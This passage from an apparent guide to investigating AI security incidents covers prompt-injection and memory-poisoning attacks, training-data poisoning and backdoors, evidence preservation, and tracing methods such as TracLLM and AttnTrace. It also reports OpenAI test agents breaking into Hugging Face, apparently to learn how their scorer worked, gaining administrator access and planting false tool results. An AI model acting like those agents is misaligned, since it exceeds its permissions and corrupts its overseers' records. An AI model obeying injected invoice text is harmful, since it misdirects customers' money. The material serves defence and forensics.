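Ratings can also make a model worse without an attack. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. It flattered users, supported their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal (a score that training tries to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened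 the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they, like the training, relied on users' approval. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, and measures such as their ratings were favourable. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on such measures. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

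OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A search for suspicious accounts would not have found the cause, because the ratings came from ordinary users who liked being agreed with. An operator who sees a model change for the worse shouldn't assume an attacker is responsible, or wait to find one before switching back to the old version.

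### Planted memories

An assistant also learns from its users through its memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes MINJA, an attack that plants false records in an agent's memory using only queries. The agent later retrieves those records while helping another user, and they mislead it. The paper reports a high success rate and recommends separating users' memories, checking users' identities more strictly and filtering prompts.

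If the bank's assistant keeps a separate memory for each customer, one customer can't use this attack on another. But an attacker may be able to get the victim to plant the record. Microsoft (2026) found companies doing this for advertising by hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button opens an AI assistant with a prompt that tells it to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These were attempts, and the count doesn't include how many assistants saved the instruction.

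Anomaly detection is poorly suited to finding these notes. A note that a customer trusts a particular investment company looks like a genuine preference, and once the assistant has saved it, recommending that company to that customer is normal behaviour.

The bank can record where each note came from and warn its staff if the assistant saves one just after opening an outside link or document. It can also compare notes across customers, because planted notes are likely to repeat the same sentence, while customers describe their preferences in different words. Asking customers to confirm every new note would prevent many planted ones, but some people would get tired of the questions and accept every note.

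### What the defences cost

The bank can freeze several references, for example from a week, a month and three months ago. Comparing current data with the oldest reveals slow changes, and comparing it with the newest helps show when a sudden change began. Each reference needs only the average, the spread and a few percentiles of each feature, so the bank doesn't have to keep customers' payments for this.

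A fixed reference raises more and more alarms about drift that no attacker caused. After a year, most features will probably differ from the reference, so someone has to decide when to replace it. Replacing it automatically every month would turn it back into a moving baseline, and replacing it during an undetected attack would build the attack's effects into the new reference.

**Fixed test inputs.** Bursztein recommends a "golden" dataset of attacks and normal content that every new classifier must handle correctly before deployment. The bank should require a fixed minimum score on this dataset, as well as comparing each classifier with the previous night's. A classifier that loses 0.1 percentage points a night could pass every nightly comparison and still be 3 points worse after a month.

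The test set has to be large and varied. If it contains 500 frauds of the type an attacker wants to hide, a fall of 5 percentage points in the detection rate means 25 more missed frauds. If it contains only 20, the same fall means one more missed fraud, which could easily be chance. Staff also have to add new types of fraud by hand, and the tests can't reveal a failure that nobody thought to test for, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

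**Caps on each source's influence.** Bursztein also advises developers to limit how many training examples each user can contribute, or to give less weight to each additional one. For the type of merchant with 400 payments a day, the training window holds 12,000 payments, so an attacker who wants to supply 5 percent of them needs 600. If the bank counts at most 10 payments per account, the attacker needs 60 accounts.

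Caps on each customer's influence put honest heavy users at a disadvantage. A small business that makes 300 such payments a month would have no more influence than a customer who makes 10, so the classifier might learn less about businesses and block more of their payments. Caps also do little against an attacker who can open accounts cheaply, and they don't correct a bias that most honest users share.

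**Delayed learning.** Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until the operator can estimate the false alarm rate reliably. If labels arrive late, the wait would have to be much longer. If the bank in the earlier example trained only on payments more than 45 days old, nearly all the fraud reports for those payments would have arrived, but the classifier would not have been trained on any fraud from the past 45 days.

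The bank could instead train on confirmed frauds immediately and hold back only the payments labelled "honest", since fraudsters gain most from false "honest" labels. But attackers could then dispute genuine payments to get a merchant's customers blocked. Bursztein describes similar abuse in 2017, when users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app. An analyst would therefore have to check disputes before the bank trained on them.

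The bank can also stop the updates whenever alarms rise, as Kloft and Laskov's guard does. But an attacker who can cause false alarms can then keep the classifier from learning about a new type of fraud.

**Human approval.** An employee who has to approve an update every night, when nearly all are harmless, will soon approve them without looking. The bank would do better to let software approve ordinary updates and call an analyst when a new classifier fails a fixed test or a feature moves far from its frozen reference. Delaying an update by a day does little harm, because yesterday's classifier is only slightly out of date.

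The analyst also needs the authority to reject an update when the measurements look good but something seems wrong. OpenAI drew this conclusion from the GPT-4o release, and has committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgements even when its user tests are favourable.

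## Preserving evidence and reconstructing what happened

When an alert looks genuine, the bank's staff should save the evidence before they try to explain the alert. Some evidence disappears within seconds, and repairs can destroy more. Restarting a server clears its memory, and deleting a malicious invoice removes the text that investigators most need to read.

### Three levels of access

What investigators can save depends on which parts of the system they can reach. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, distinguish three levels:

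- White-box access covers the model's weights, its training data and the records of how it was made. A model's developer usually has this.
- Grey-box access covers the logs, prompts, retrieval store and tool calls of a deployed system, but not the weights or training data. Companies that rent a model are usually in this position.
- Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and behaviour visible from outside. A regulator who arrives after the incident may start with nothing else.

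The bank has white-box access to its fraud classifier and grey-box access to its assistant. The paper acknowledges that real access is often patchier. For instance, an investigator might have the weights but not the training data.

The paper's main example is an invented financial advice firm whose assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm's logs show that its payment checks ran as configured and that a suspicious document in the retrieval store doesn't reproduce the behaviour on its own. Only the model's provider can link the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The regulator sees harmful outputs, but the provider has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that someone other than the victim often holds the evidence that best explains an incident.

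This is a serious problem when the fault lies in the model. It matters less for an indirect prompt injection, because the bank itself has the most telling evidence if it saved what the model read.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their framework as "a first scaffold, not a validated standard". Nobody has yet tested it on a collection of real investigations.

### The order in which evidence disappears

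Investigators of ordinary computers collect the shortest-lived evidence first, for example by copying a machine's memory before its disks. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar nine-step order for AI systems. The last column applies this order to the bank's assistant.

| Step | Evidence | How it disappears | Who can save it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the chips that run the model | The next request may overwrite it | Supplier, with tools installed beforehand |
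| 2 | The full text the model read | It goes with the request unless software logs it | Bank |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | They pass in moments | Bank and supplier, if they are already capturing traffic |
| 4 | Memory of the servers that run the surrounding software | A restart clears it | Bank and supplier, each for its own servers |
| 5 | Request and response logs | Scheduled deletion | Bank and supplier |
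| 6 | Retrieval store | People add, edit and remove documents | Bank |
| 7 | Saved tool records and the assistant's memory | New notes replace old ones | Bank |
| 8 | Weights and checkpoints | They are fairly stable | Supplier |
| 9 | Training data and lineage | They are the most stable | Supplier |

The bank shouldn't follow this order rigidly. Its logs last for months, but a customer can delete an uploaded invoice in seconds, so the bank should save the invoice first. If a model keeps learning, the weights and data in steps 8 and 9 can also disappear sooner than the logs. Each night, the fraud classifier's update may overwrite the checkpoint that scored the previous day's payments, and a day of training data leaves the window.

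### The first day after an unauthorised payment

Suppose the bank is investigating the payment in the earlier sample record. At 09:14 on 5 October, the assistant read invoice 88213 and sent €480 to an account ending in 2291, although the merchant's account ends in 7045. At 10:00, a check that compares payees with invoices raised an alert.

By 10:00, the chip memory and network traffic are gone, so the bank depends on the record its software wrote at 09:14. Over the next hour, an analyst copies the record, calculates the copy's hash and stores both where the assistant's administrators can't change them. The analyst then saves the invoice, the other retrieved passages, the customer's memory notes and the standing instructions. The team copies the servers' memory before anyone restarts them and suspends scheduled deletion. It also saves the fraud model's current checkpoint, which let the payment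 through, before that night's update replaces it.

Each copy needs a chain of custody, which is a record of who made the copy, when and from where, and everyone who has handled it since. Without this record, the bank would find it hard to show a court that nobody altered the invoice after the alert.

Between 11:00 and 12:00, the bank asks the supplier to preserve its logs of the request and to say which model version answered. The bank should ask early because the supplier may delete the logs or update the model. Under a zero-retention contract, the supplier has no text to preserve, but it may still know the model version and which server handled the request.

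**12:00 to 14:00.** The analyst combines the records into a timeline:

| Recorded time (UTC) | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 09:13:40 | The customer's account uploads invoice 88213 | Retrieval store |
| 09:14:05 | The bank accepts payment 55190 | Payment system |
| 09:14:07 | The customer asks the assistant to pay the invoice | Request record |
| 09:14:09 | The assistant confirms the payment | Request record |
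| 10:00:00 | The payee check raises an alert | SIEM |

The payment appears to come two seconds before the request that caused it. The shared trace identifier links the two, so the analyst compares the systems' clocks and finds that the payment system's clock is three seconds slow. The payment therefore happened at 09:14:08. The analyst notes the correction in the timeline and leaves the original record unchanged.

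**14:00 to 16:00.** The analyst searches for the injected sentence and finds it in four more invoices. The earliest is from 2 October, which moves the start of the incident to three days before the alert. An attacker can reword the sentence, so the analyst also searches for all payments to the account ending 2291.

**From 16:00 to 18:00**, the team compares possible causes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list poisoning, backdoors, injections, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), drift and tampered or substituted models. They also include the possibility that nobody attacked the system and a working model produced a harmful output. Here, the assistant might have misread a badly scanned invoice. But the number ending 2291 appears only in a sentence addressed to the assistant, which makes an injection much more likely.

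### Microsoft's playbook for Copilot and Azure AI

Microsoft's June 2026 playbook gives investigators a three-step procedure for Copilot and for Azure AI, which companies use to run their own AI applications. Investigators first establish who used the system, when, and through which service (scope). They then find out what the system read and whether that fits the user's normal work (context). Finally, they use those facts to interpret alerts for injections, unusual use or exposed passwords (signal). Examining alerts last makes analysts less likely to treat everything around an alarming alert as part of an attack.

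The records are in several places. TechInformed, a trade publication, quotes the playbook's warning that "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text." The main sources are:

| Source | Metadata or content | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Purview audit log | Metadata | User, time, application and the files or emails Copilot read |
| Purview eDiscovery and DSPM for AI | Content | Prompts and responses |
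| Sentinel's SecurityAlert table | Metadata | Azure AI alerts about jailbreaks and exposed credentials |
| AzureActivity | Metadata | Administrative actions, such as changing a deployment or listing keys |

Microsoft's description of the audit log also lists fields for the model's name and version. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, the log contains each conversation's identifier but not its text, and Microsoft says only that DSPM for AI "attempts to retrieve" the text. Investigators should therefore check in advance that they can get it.

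Missing metadata can also mislead investigators. In 2025 Microsoft closed a gap in Copilot's audit records, and Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix and found that the records listed files as they should (*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, 2025). For incidents before the fix, a file's absence from the log is weak evidence that Copilot didn't read it.

The log also has a flag called JailbreakDetected, which the playbook treats as a potential sign of a jailbreak. The flag shows only that a detector reacted to a prompt, which may have been harmless or a failed attempt. An Azure AI jailbreak alert may also concern an attempt that a filter blocked. To find out whether an attack worked, the investigator has to read the response and check what the system did next. A request without a flag may still be an attack, since EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier.

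The playbook suggests checking any user with more than 50 Copilot events in an hour. An enthusiastic employee, an automated workflow or a software test could easily reach that rate, which is one event every 72 seconds. A thief using a stolen account could stay below the threshold at 40 events an hour and still generate 960 a day. Comparing each user's activity with their own history would catch some of this misuse.

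Combining records gives stronger evidence. For example, the playbook includes a search for administrative actions within an hour of an alert about exposed credentials. If someone lists the service's keys soon after the alert, they may have used the credentials to gain further access. Staff should replace exposed credentials even if they find no such action. Some agents don't require a login, so investigators may never learn who sent a request.

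The bank can't use Microsoft's queries on an assistant it built elsewhere, but it can ask the same questions in the same order.

### Why replaying a request may not reproduce the attack

The bank may want to resend the 09:14 request to see whether the assistant makes the same payment. Microsoft points out that in ordinary incident response, the same input produces the same fault. With a language model, the second answer may differ for four reasons.

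**Sampling.** The software picked the 96 tokens of the assistant's answer and payment request partly at random. If each had a 98 percent chance of being picked again, a replay would match all 96 about 14 percent of the time. Reusing the recorded seed reproduces the random numbers, but the other causes below can still make the replay differ.

**Numerical effects.** Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. BF16, a compact format common in language models, keeps only eight significant binary digits. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

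The order of addition can depend on other customers' requests, because servers process requests in batches and the batch size affects how the software divides its sums. Even if the software always picks the most likely token, a tiny difference in the results can change which of two nearly equal candidates it picks. The rest of the answer then continues from a different token. The investigator can't recreate the batch without knowing what traffic the supplier's server was handling at 09:14.

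*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured such effects without random sampling, across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. According to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9 percent and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. The outputs of models that reason before answering diverged on nearly every problem within about the first 100 tokens. Using FP32, a more precise number format, removed most of the variation.

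The bank can replay the saved input so that later edits to its documents and memory notes don't affect the replay. Saving the input doesn't preserve the model, though, and "assistant-latest" may refer to a different one by the time of the replay.

Engineers can remove the numerical effects. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published software in 2025 that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It slows matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's work, by about 20 percent, and it works only when the replay uses the same type of chip as the original request. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* extends the approach to give identical results on different types of chip. Such software helps to reproduce an attack only if the supplier was already using it when it answered the original request.

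Without it, the bank can replay the request many times with a dummy payment tool and count how often the assistant tries to pay the wrong account. If the true rate is 5 percent, the bank needs 59 replays for a 95 percent chance of seeing this at least once. Seeing it once shows that the request can lead to such a payment, provided the model hasn't changed.

### Testing whether the model has changed

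Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for whether a service still runs the expected model. The bank could adapt it as follows:

1. Before any incident, the bank sends a fixed set of prompts to the model, collects several answers to each, and saves them as a reference.
2. During the investigation, it sends the same prompts with the same settings and collects new answers.
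3. It measures the similarity *k* of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. For each prompt it then calculates the squared maximum mean discrepancy, MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x′*)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)], where *x* and *x′* are reference answers, *y* and *y′* are new ones, and E means the average.
4. It shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the result. If the original value is higher than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

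Suppose a model used to answer a question "yes" 90 percent of the time and "no" 10 percent, but now answers "yes" 60 percent of the time. Two old answers match with probability 0.82, two new ones with probability 0.52, and an old and a new one with probability 0.58. MMD² is therefore 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. It would be zero if the proportions had stayed the same.

Gao and colleagues' test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent across various kinds of change, using an average of just 10 answers per prompt. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta had released.

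A later paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), found the test less dependable. The test detected changes to smaller models less than 20 percent of the time, and usually only about 5 percent, which a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate would achieve by chance. Two copies of the same model could also give considerably different answers because of the software that ran them, so a positive result doesn't prove that the weights changed.

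A supplier could also swap the model for only some requests, a case that *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) covers. If the replacement answers a share *q* of requests, MMD² is multiplied by *q*². In the yes-or-no example, a replacement that answers one request in ten would cut MMD² from 0.18 to 0.0018, which is very hard to detect. The paper's test needs full access to a reference copy of the model, which the bank doesn't have.

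The bank can still collect its reference answers every day. Collecting 10 answers to each of 100 prompts takes 1,000 requests, or 0.1 percent of its daily traffic. A clear difference between the answers from 5 October and those from the day of the replay would give investigators reason not to rely on the replay. Finding no difference would be only weak evidence that the model is the same.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun want suppliers to provide something stronger, which they call model version attestation. This would be a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the model version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. They present it as a capability the field still needs.

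### What logs revealed about the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The published investigations show how much one can learn from detailed agent logs.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company used language models to analyse the attacker's action log. The company recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days from logs on a code sandbox the agent had used, according to its timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). An analyst who spent one minute on each action would need about 293 hours to review them.

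Neither company could work out the whole incident from its own records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an account with another company, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after discovering the break-in. While investigating, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

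The agents' reasoning added evidence about their motive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, whereas Hugging Face believed the motive was to steal the test's solutions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files they had exchanged. It could trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and estimated that about 1,200 agents had communicated and 700 had joined the attack.

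To check how complete its evidence was, METR also picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

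But the agents had planted false tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. METR also could not rule out that messages had been edited or deleted, because OpenAI copied them on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them.

The analysis had weaknesses too. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The model missed a large amount of data for one draft chart, reported differences between two datasets that did not exist, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR noticed no deliberate deception but was not confident it would have noticed any. The investigation also depended on OpenAI, which supplied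 the data, set the dates to investigate and could remove non-public information from the report.

### Grading the findings

A report should give a level of confidence for each claim, because one incident usually involves both facts and guesses. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example, the final report assigns high confidence to the provider's finding about poisoned training data and medium confidence to the firm's account of how the harm reached customers. It assigns low confidence to the behaviour seen from outside because the model has since changed.

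Their grades follow the level of access, but this is only a rough guide. The bank has only grey-box access to its assistant, yet it can be almost certain where the money went. It would do better to grade each claim on its own evidence:

| Claim | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sent €480 to the account ending 2291 | The request record and payment system agree | High |
| Invoice 88213 contained an instruction to do so | The saved invoice matches the hash recorded at 09:14 | High |
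| The instruction caused the payment | The account number appears nowhere else in the input | Medium until further tests |
| The customer did not write the instruction | The customer's statement | Low |
| The bank has found every affected customer | A search for one sentence and one account | Low |

The bank should also say what evidence would change each grade. For instance, the original email from the merchant could show whether the invoice already contained the instruction when the customer received it. A conclusion that depends on several claims is less certain than any of them. If three independent claims each have a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 73 percent.

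### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The term covers only grave outcomes, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers generally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, and less time in the gravest cases. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause, so it should save a copy before making repairs. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, the deployer takes on the duties in Article 73.

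Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so in practice the duty starts on the dates the Digital Omnibus set for those systems, beginning with 2 December 2027. It is less clear when the duty formally starts, because Article 73 is in the Act's chapter on monitoring systems after release, not the chapter on high-risk requirements, and the Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. A company that is unsure whether the duty already applies should get legal advice before an incident.

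The bank's two models probably fall outside Article 73, and a false payment of €480 is unlikely to count as a serious incident. The bank may still have to report the payment under financial or data protection law, and it can use the same timeline and graded findings in that report.

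## Tracing an attack to its cause

The bank's investigators had only medium confidence that a sentence in invoice 88213 caused the €480 payment. They can test this by using the saved evidence to resend the request with a dummy payment tool, 100 times with the original invoice and 100 times with that sentence deleted. Suppose the assistant tries to pay the account ending 2291 in 60 of the first 100 replays and in none of the second 100. The true rate without the sentence could still be as high as about 3 percent, but this is so far below 60 percent that the sentence is almost certainly the cause.

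This case was easy because the staff already suspected one sentence. Often they have only a bad output and several possible causes.

### Telling rival causes apart

A bad output may come from injected text, a document with false information, poisoned training data that makes the model wrong about a whole type of input, a backdoor, a replaced model, or an error that no attacker caused. Together, the seven tests below can tell any two of these six causes apart, but each test distinguishes only between the causes named in its row.

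| Test | Cause if the bad output stops | Cause if it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the suspicious passage | Injected text or false document | Poisoned training data or replaced model |
| Replace the passage with a clean copy of the genuine document | Injected text or false document | Honest error |
| Keep the passage but ask an unrelated question | False document | Injected text |
| Send the same input to an unrelated model | Backdoor | Injected text or false document |
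| Reword the whole input but keep its meaning | Backdoor | Poisoned training data |
| Go back to the approved model version | Replaced model | Backdoor, poisoned training data or honest error |
| Retrain without the suspicious data | Backdoor or poisoned training data | Honest error |

These tests can misidentify the cause. If an attacker's instruction applies to only one question, it will look like a false document when the investigator asks about something else. An injection tuned to one model may fail on another and look like a backdoor. Investigators should therefore read the passage as well and run each test many times.

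The bank can run the first five tests on its assistant, but it needs the supplier's help to restore an old version or retrain the model. It can run all the tests that apply to the fraud classifier, but it also has to consider evasion, which can fool a classifier that hasn't been poisoned.

An incident can also have more than one cause. In their invented case of the financial advice firm, Dehghantanha and Homayoun include weak checks on the transaction tool among the possible causes. At the bank, the injected sentence led the assistant to choose the wrong account, and the tool's permissions allowed the payment to go through.

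### How TracLLM searches a long input

If an assistant read 200 passages before it gave a bad answer, the investigator has to find which of them caused it. Deleting one passage at a time won't reveal the cause when two passages contain the same instruction, because the remaining one still produces the bad answer. The investigator could instead test each passage alone, but that misses passages that cause the bad answer only in combination. For example, one might say that a merchant has a "preferred account" ending 2291, and another that the assistant must always pay preferred accounts.

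The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team, handles both cases. Let *v*(*R*) be the probability that the model produces the bad output when it reads only the passages in *R*. With *n* passages in total, the Shapley value of passage *T* is

φ(*T*) = Σ [|*R*|! (*n* − |*R*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*R* ∪ {*T*}) − *v*(*R*)],

where the sum covers every set *R* of the other passages. It is the average increase in the probability when *T* joins the input, over all the orders in which the passages could be added. If two passages produce the output only together, each gets a value of ½. If either is enough, each also gets ½, whereas deleting one at a time would give both a score of zero.

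An exact calculation for 200 passages is impossible because they form about 10⁶⁰ sets. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, narrow the search by scoring groups of passages. To find the five most responsible passages among 200, their method works as follows:

1. It divides the list in half repeatedly until it has more than five groups, which gives eight groups of 25.
2. It adds the groups to the model's input one by one in a random order, and records how much each raises the probability of the bad output. It repeats this with 20 different orders.
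3. It scores each group by averaging only the largest 20 percent of its increases, here four of the 20. A passage that needs a partner adds nothing when it comes first, so a full average would understate its role.
4. It keeps the five groups with the highest scores, discards the rest, and splits each remaining group in half.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until each of the five groups is a single passage. For 200 passages this takes up to six rounds and at most 58 group scores.

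The method also runs the search with two simpler scores, one from testing each group alone and one from removing it, and gives each passage the highest of its three results.

Wang and colleagues proved that the search, with exact Shapley values, finds all the passages responsible for the output if the output requires every one of them, or if any one is enough to produce it. The search must also be set to find at least as many passages as are responsible. The proof does not cover attacks that mix the two patterns.

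### How accurate TracLLM is

The researchers ran their main tests on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. To test prompt injection, they used 100 long documents from each of three collections: MuSiQue (Wikipedia paragraphs), NarrativeQA (stories) and QMSum (meeting transcripts). They inserted an instruction five times into each document and divided the text into 100-word passages. To test false documents, they used three question-answering collections with 2.7 to 8.8 million texts each. They planted five false texts for each of 100 questions, and the model read 50 retrieved texts per question.

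Precision is the share of flagged passages that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious passages that the method flags. The table also includes AttnTrace, a newer method.

| Collection | TracLLM precision / recall | Seconds per output | AttnTrace precision / recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.94 / 0.77 | 404 | 0.99 / 0.81 | 22 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.96 / 0.84 | 645 | 0.96 / 0.85 | 44 |
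| QMSum | 0.98 / 0.77 | 359 | 0.99 / 0.78 | 19 |
| NQ | 0.89 / 0.89 | 144 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 9 |
| HotpotQA | 0.80 / 0.80 | 135 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 8 |
| MS-MARCO | 0.78 / 0.79 | 96 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 6 |

TracLLM's recall on the first three collections understates how well it works. The method flags only five passages, but a document often contains more than five malicious ones because an inserted instruction can span two passages.

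The same limit lowers precision when there are few malicious passages. With one inserted instruction, TracLLM found 93 percent of the malicious passages, but only 24 percent of the passages it flagged were malicious. The bank should therefore treat the five flagged passages as suspects and delete each one in turn to see whether the output changes. Removing all five from the MuSiQue documents, which had three inserted instructions, reduced the attack's success rate from 77 to 3 percent.

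Scoring each passage alone is much faster than TracLLM and did almost as well in the main tests. On MuSiQue, it took 4 seconds and gave the same precision and recall. It failed when the attack depended on two passages together, finding only 14 percent of the malicious passages in the injection test, while TracLLM found 95 percent. An investigator can start by scoring passages individually and use TracLLM if no single passage explains the output.

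Asking a language model which passages it relied on is also quick, but attackers can manipulate the answer. On NQ, GPT-4o's precision fell from 0.88 to 0.50 when the false texts included a request not to cite them.

### Faster tracing with attention weights

TracLLM is slow because it reruns the model for each combination of passages. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model's attention weights, which measure how much each output token draws on each input token.

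A simple average of these weights over a passage works poorly for two reasons. Most of the useful signal sits in a few tokens, such as full stops, so AttnTrace averages only the five tokens with the highest weights. Attention also spreads out when several passages contain the same instruction, so each one looks less important. AttnTrace therefore gives the model a random 40 percent of the passages at a time, which often separates the competing ones, and repeats this 30 times. A passage's final score is

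α = (1/30) Σ *e*ᵦ,

where *e*ᵦ is its top-five average in round *b*, or zero if the passage was left out of that round.

The bank can't read the attention weights of the model it rents, but it can give the input and the bad output to an open model and trace the output there. In one test, GPT-5 produced outputs from documents with three inserted instructions, and tracing those outputs with Llama 3.1 8B found 92 percent of the malicious passages. In another, GPT-4o-mini wrote a glowing review of a scientific paper that contained hidden instructions to reviewers' language models. AttnTrace searched the paper's 18,350 words in 36 seconds and gave the highest score to the segment with the instructions.

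The open model shows which passage would have influenced it, but a different passage may have influenced the rented model. The bank should confirm the result by deleting the identified passage and replaying the request on the rented model.

Tracing can also help a detector that struggles with long inputs. DataSentinel, a detector of injected instructions, flagged every harmless long input in one experiment. When it examined only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, its false positive rate fell to 6 percent, but it missed up to 21 percent of attacks, depending on the type.

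### Finding the rest of the poison in a retrieval store

These methods examine only the passages the model read. If an attacker has planted 20 documents about transfer fees and the software retrieves five at a time, removing those five lets the next five take their place.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, which starts from a question that produced a wrong answer. It retrieves the texts most relevant to that question and uses a language model to identify those responsible for the error. It repeats these steps until the top results contain no more poisoned texts. This avoids searching the whole store, which would take too long and flag more innocent texts. But it checks only questions the investigator already knows about, so documents planted for other questions remain.

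*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces a wrong answer to a retrieved passage and then to the characters in it that best explain the error. It works with a rented model, and the investigator doesn't need to know how the attacker planted the text. This would help the bank find a single account number that someone has changed in a 40-page fee schedule.

RAGForensics also needs someone to notice that an answer is wrong. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents *TRACE*, which searches the documents for tokens of the attacker's intended answer without knowing that answer beforehand. The paper reports that TRACE detects more poison than RAGForensics and takes less time per question. TRACE's developers ran this comparison with their own reimplementation of RAGForensics, so an independent test would be more convincing.

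Once the bank has the document, its upload records show which account added it. If that account belongs to a customer whose password someone stole, investigators continue with conventional methods.

### Why training data is harder to trace

A programmer who finds a wrong result can often work backwards through the code to the line that produced it. Chakarov, Nori and colleagues explain in *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) why this fails for a learned model. In logistic regression, a simple classifier, the output for an input *x* is 1/(1 + e^(−θ·*x*)), where θ is the list of weights. The output can depend on every weight, and every weight depends on all the training examples, so working backwards leads to the entire dataset.

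Changing one example at a time doesn't help much either. In the paper's illustration, a classifier mistakes a car for an animal because all five cars in its training data are labeled "animal". Correcting one label makes no difference. The researchers compare this to an election won by 56 votes to 45, where all 56 voters contributed to the result but none decided it alone.

The tool Psi considers many versions of the training data with different labels, and counts how often changing one example's label changes the classifier's decision. The examples with the highest counts are the most likely causes. Psi reuses values saved during the original training to avoid retraining the classifier for every version. It supported logistic regression and boosted decision trees. In experiments where 10 percent of the labels were wrong, it found many of the errors when they followed a pattern. Random errors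 were harder to find in data that was already noisy.

### Poison Forensics

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method for neural networks that searches for groups of poisoned examples. It starts with the full training data and one failing input *a* for which the model *F* gave the wrong answer *y*. It then removes innocent examples as follows:

1. For each training example *x*, it calculates the gradient ∇ℓ(*F*(*x*), NULL) for the weights of the network's last layer. A gradient shows how a small change in each weight would change the loss ℓ, which measures error. NULL is an artificial label that gives every class the same probability, so the gradient estimates how the weights would change if the model forgot *x*.
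2. It divides the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. It makes the model forget one cluster, *D*₁, by training it a little further to minimise Σ ℓ(*F*(*x*), NULL) over *D*₁ plus Σ ℓ(*F*(*x*), *y*ₓ) over the remaining data, where *y*ₓ is each example's own label. The result is a new model, *F*⁻.
4. It compares the two models on the failing input. If ℓ(*F*(*a*), *y*) ≥ ℓ(*F*⁻(*a*), *y*), forgetting *D*₁ has not weakened the attack, so the method treats *D*₁ as innocent and removes it from the suspects.
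5. It divides the remaining suspects again, and stops when it can't remove any more.

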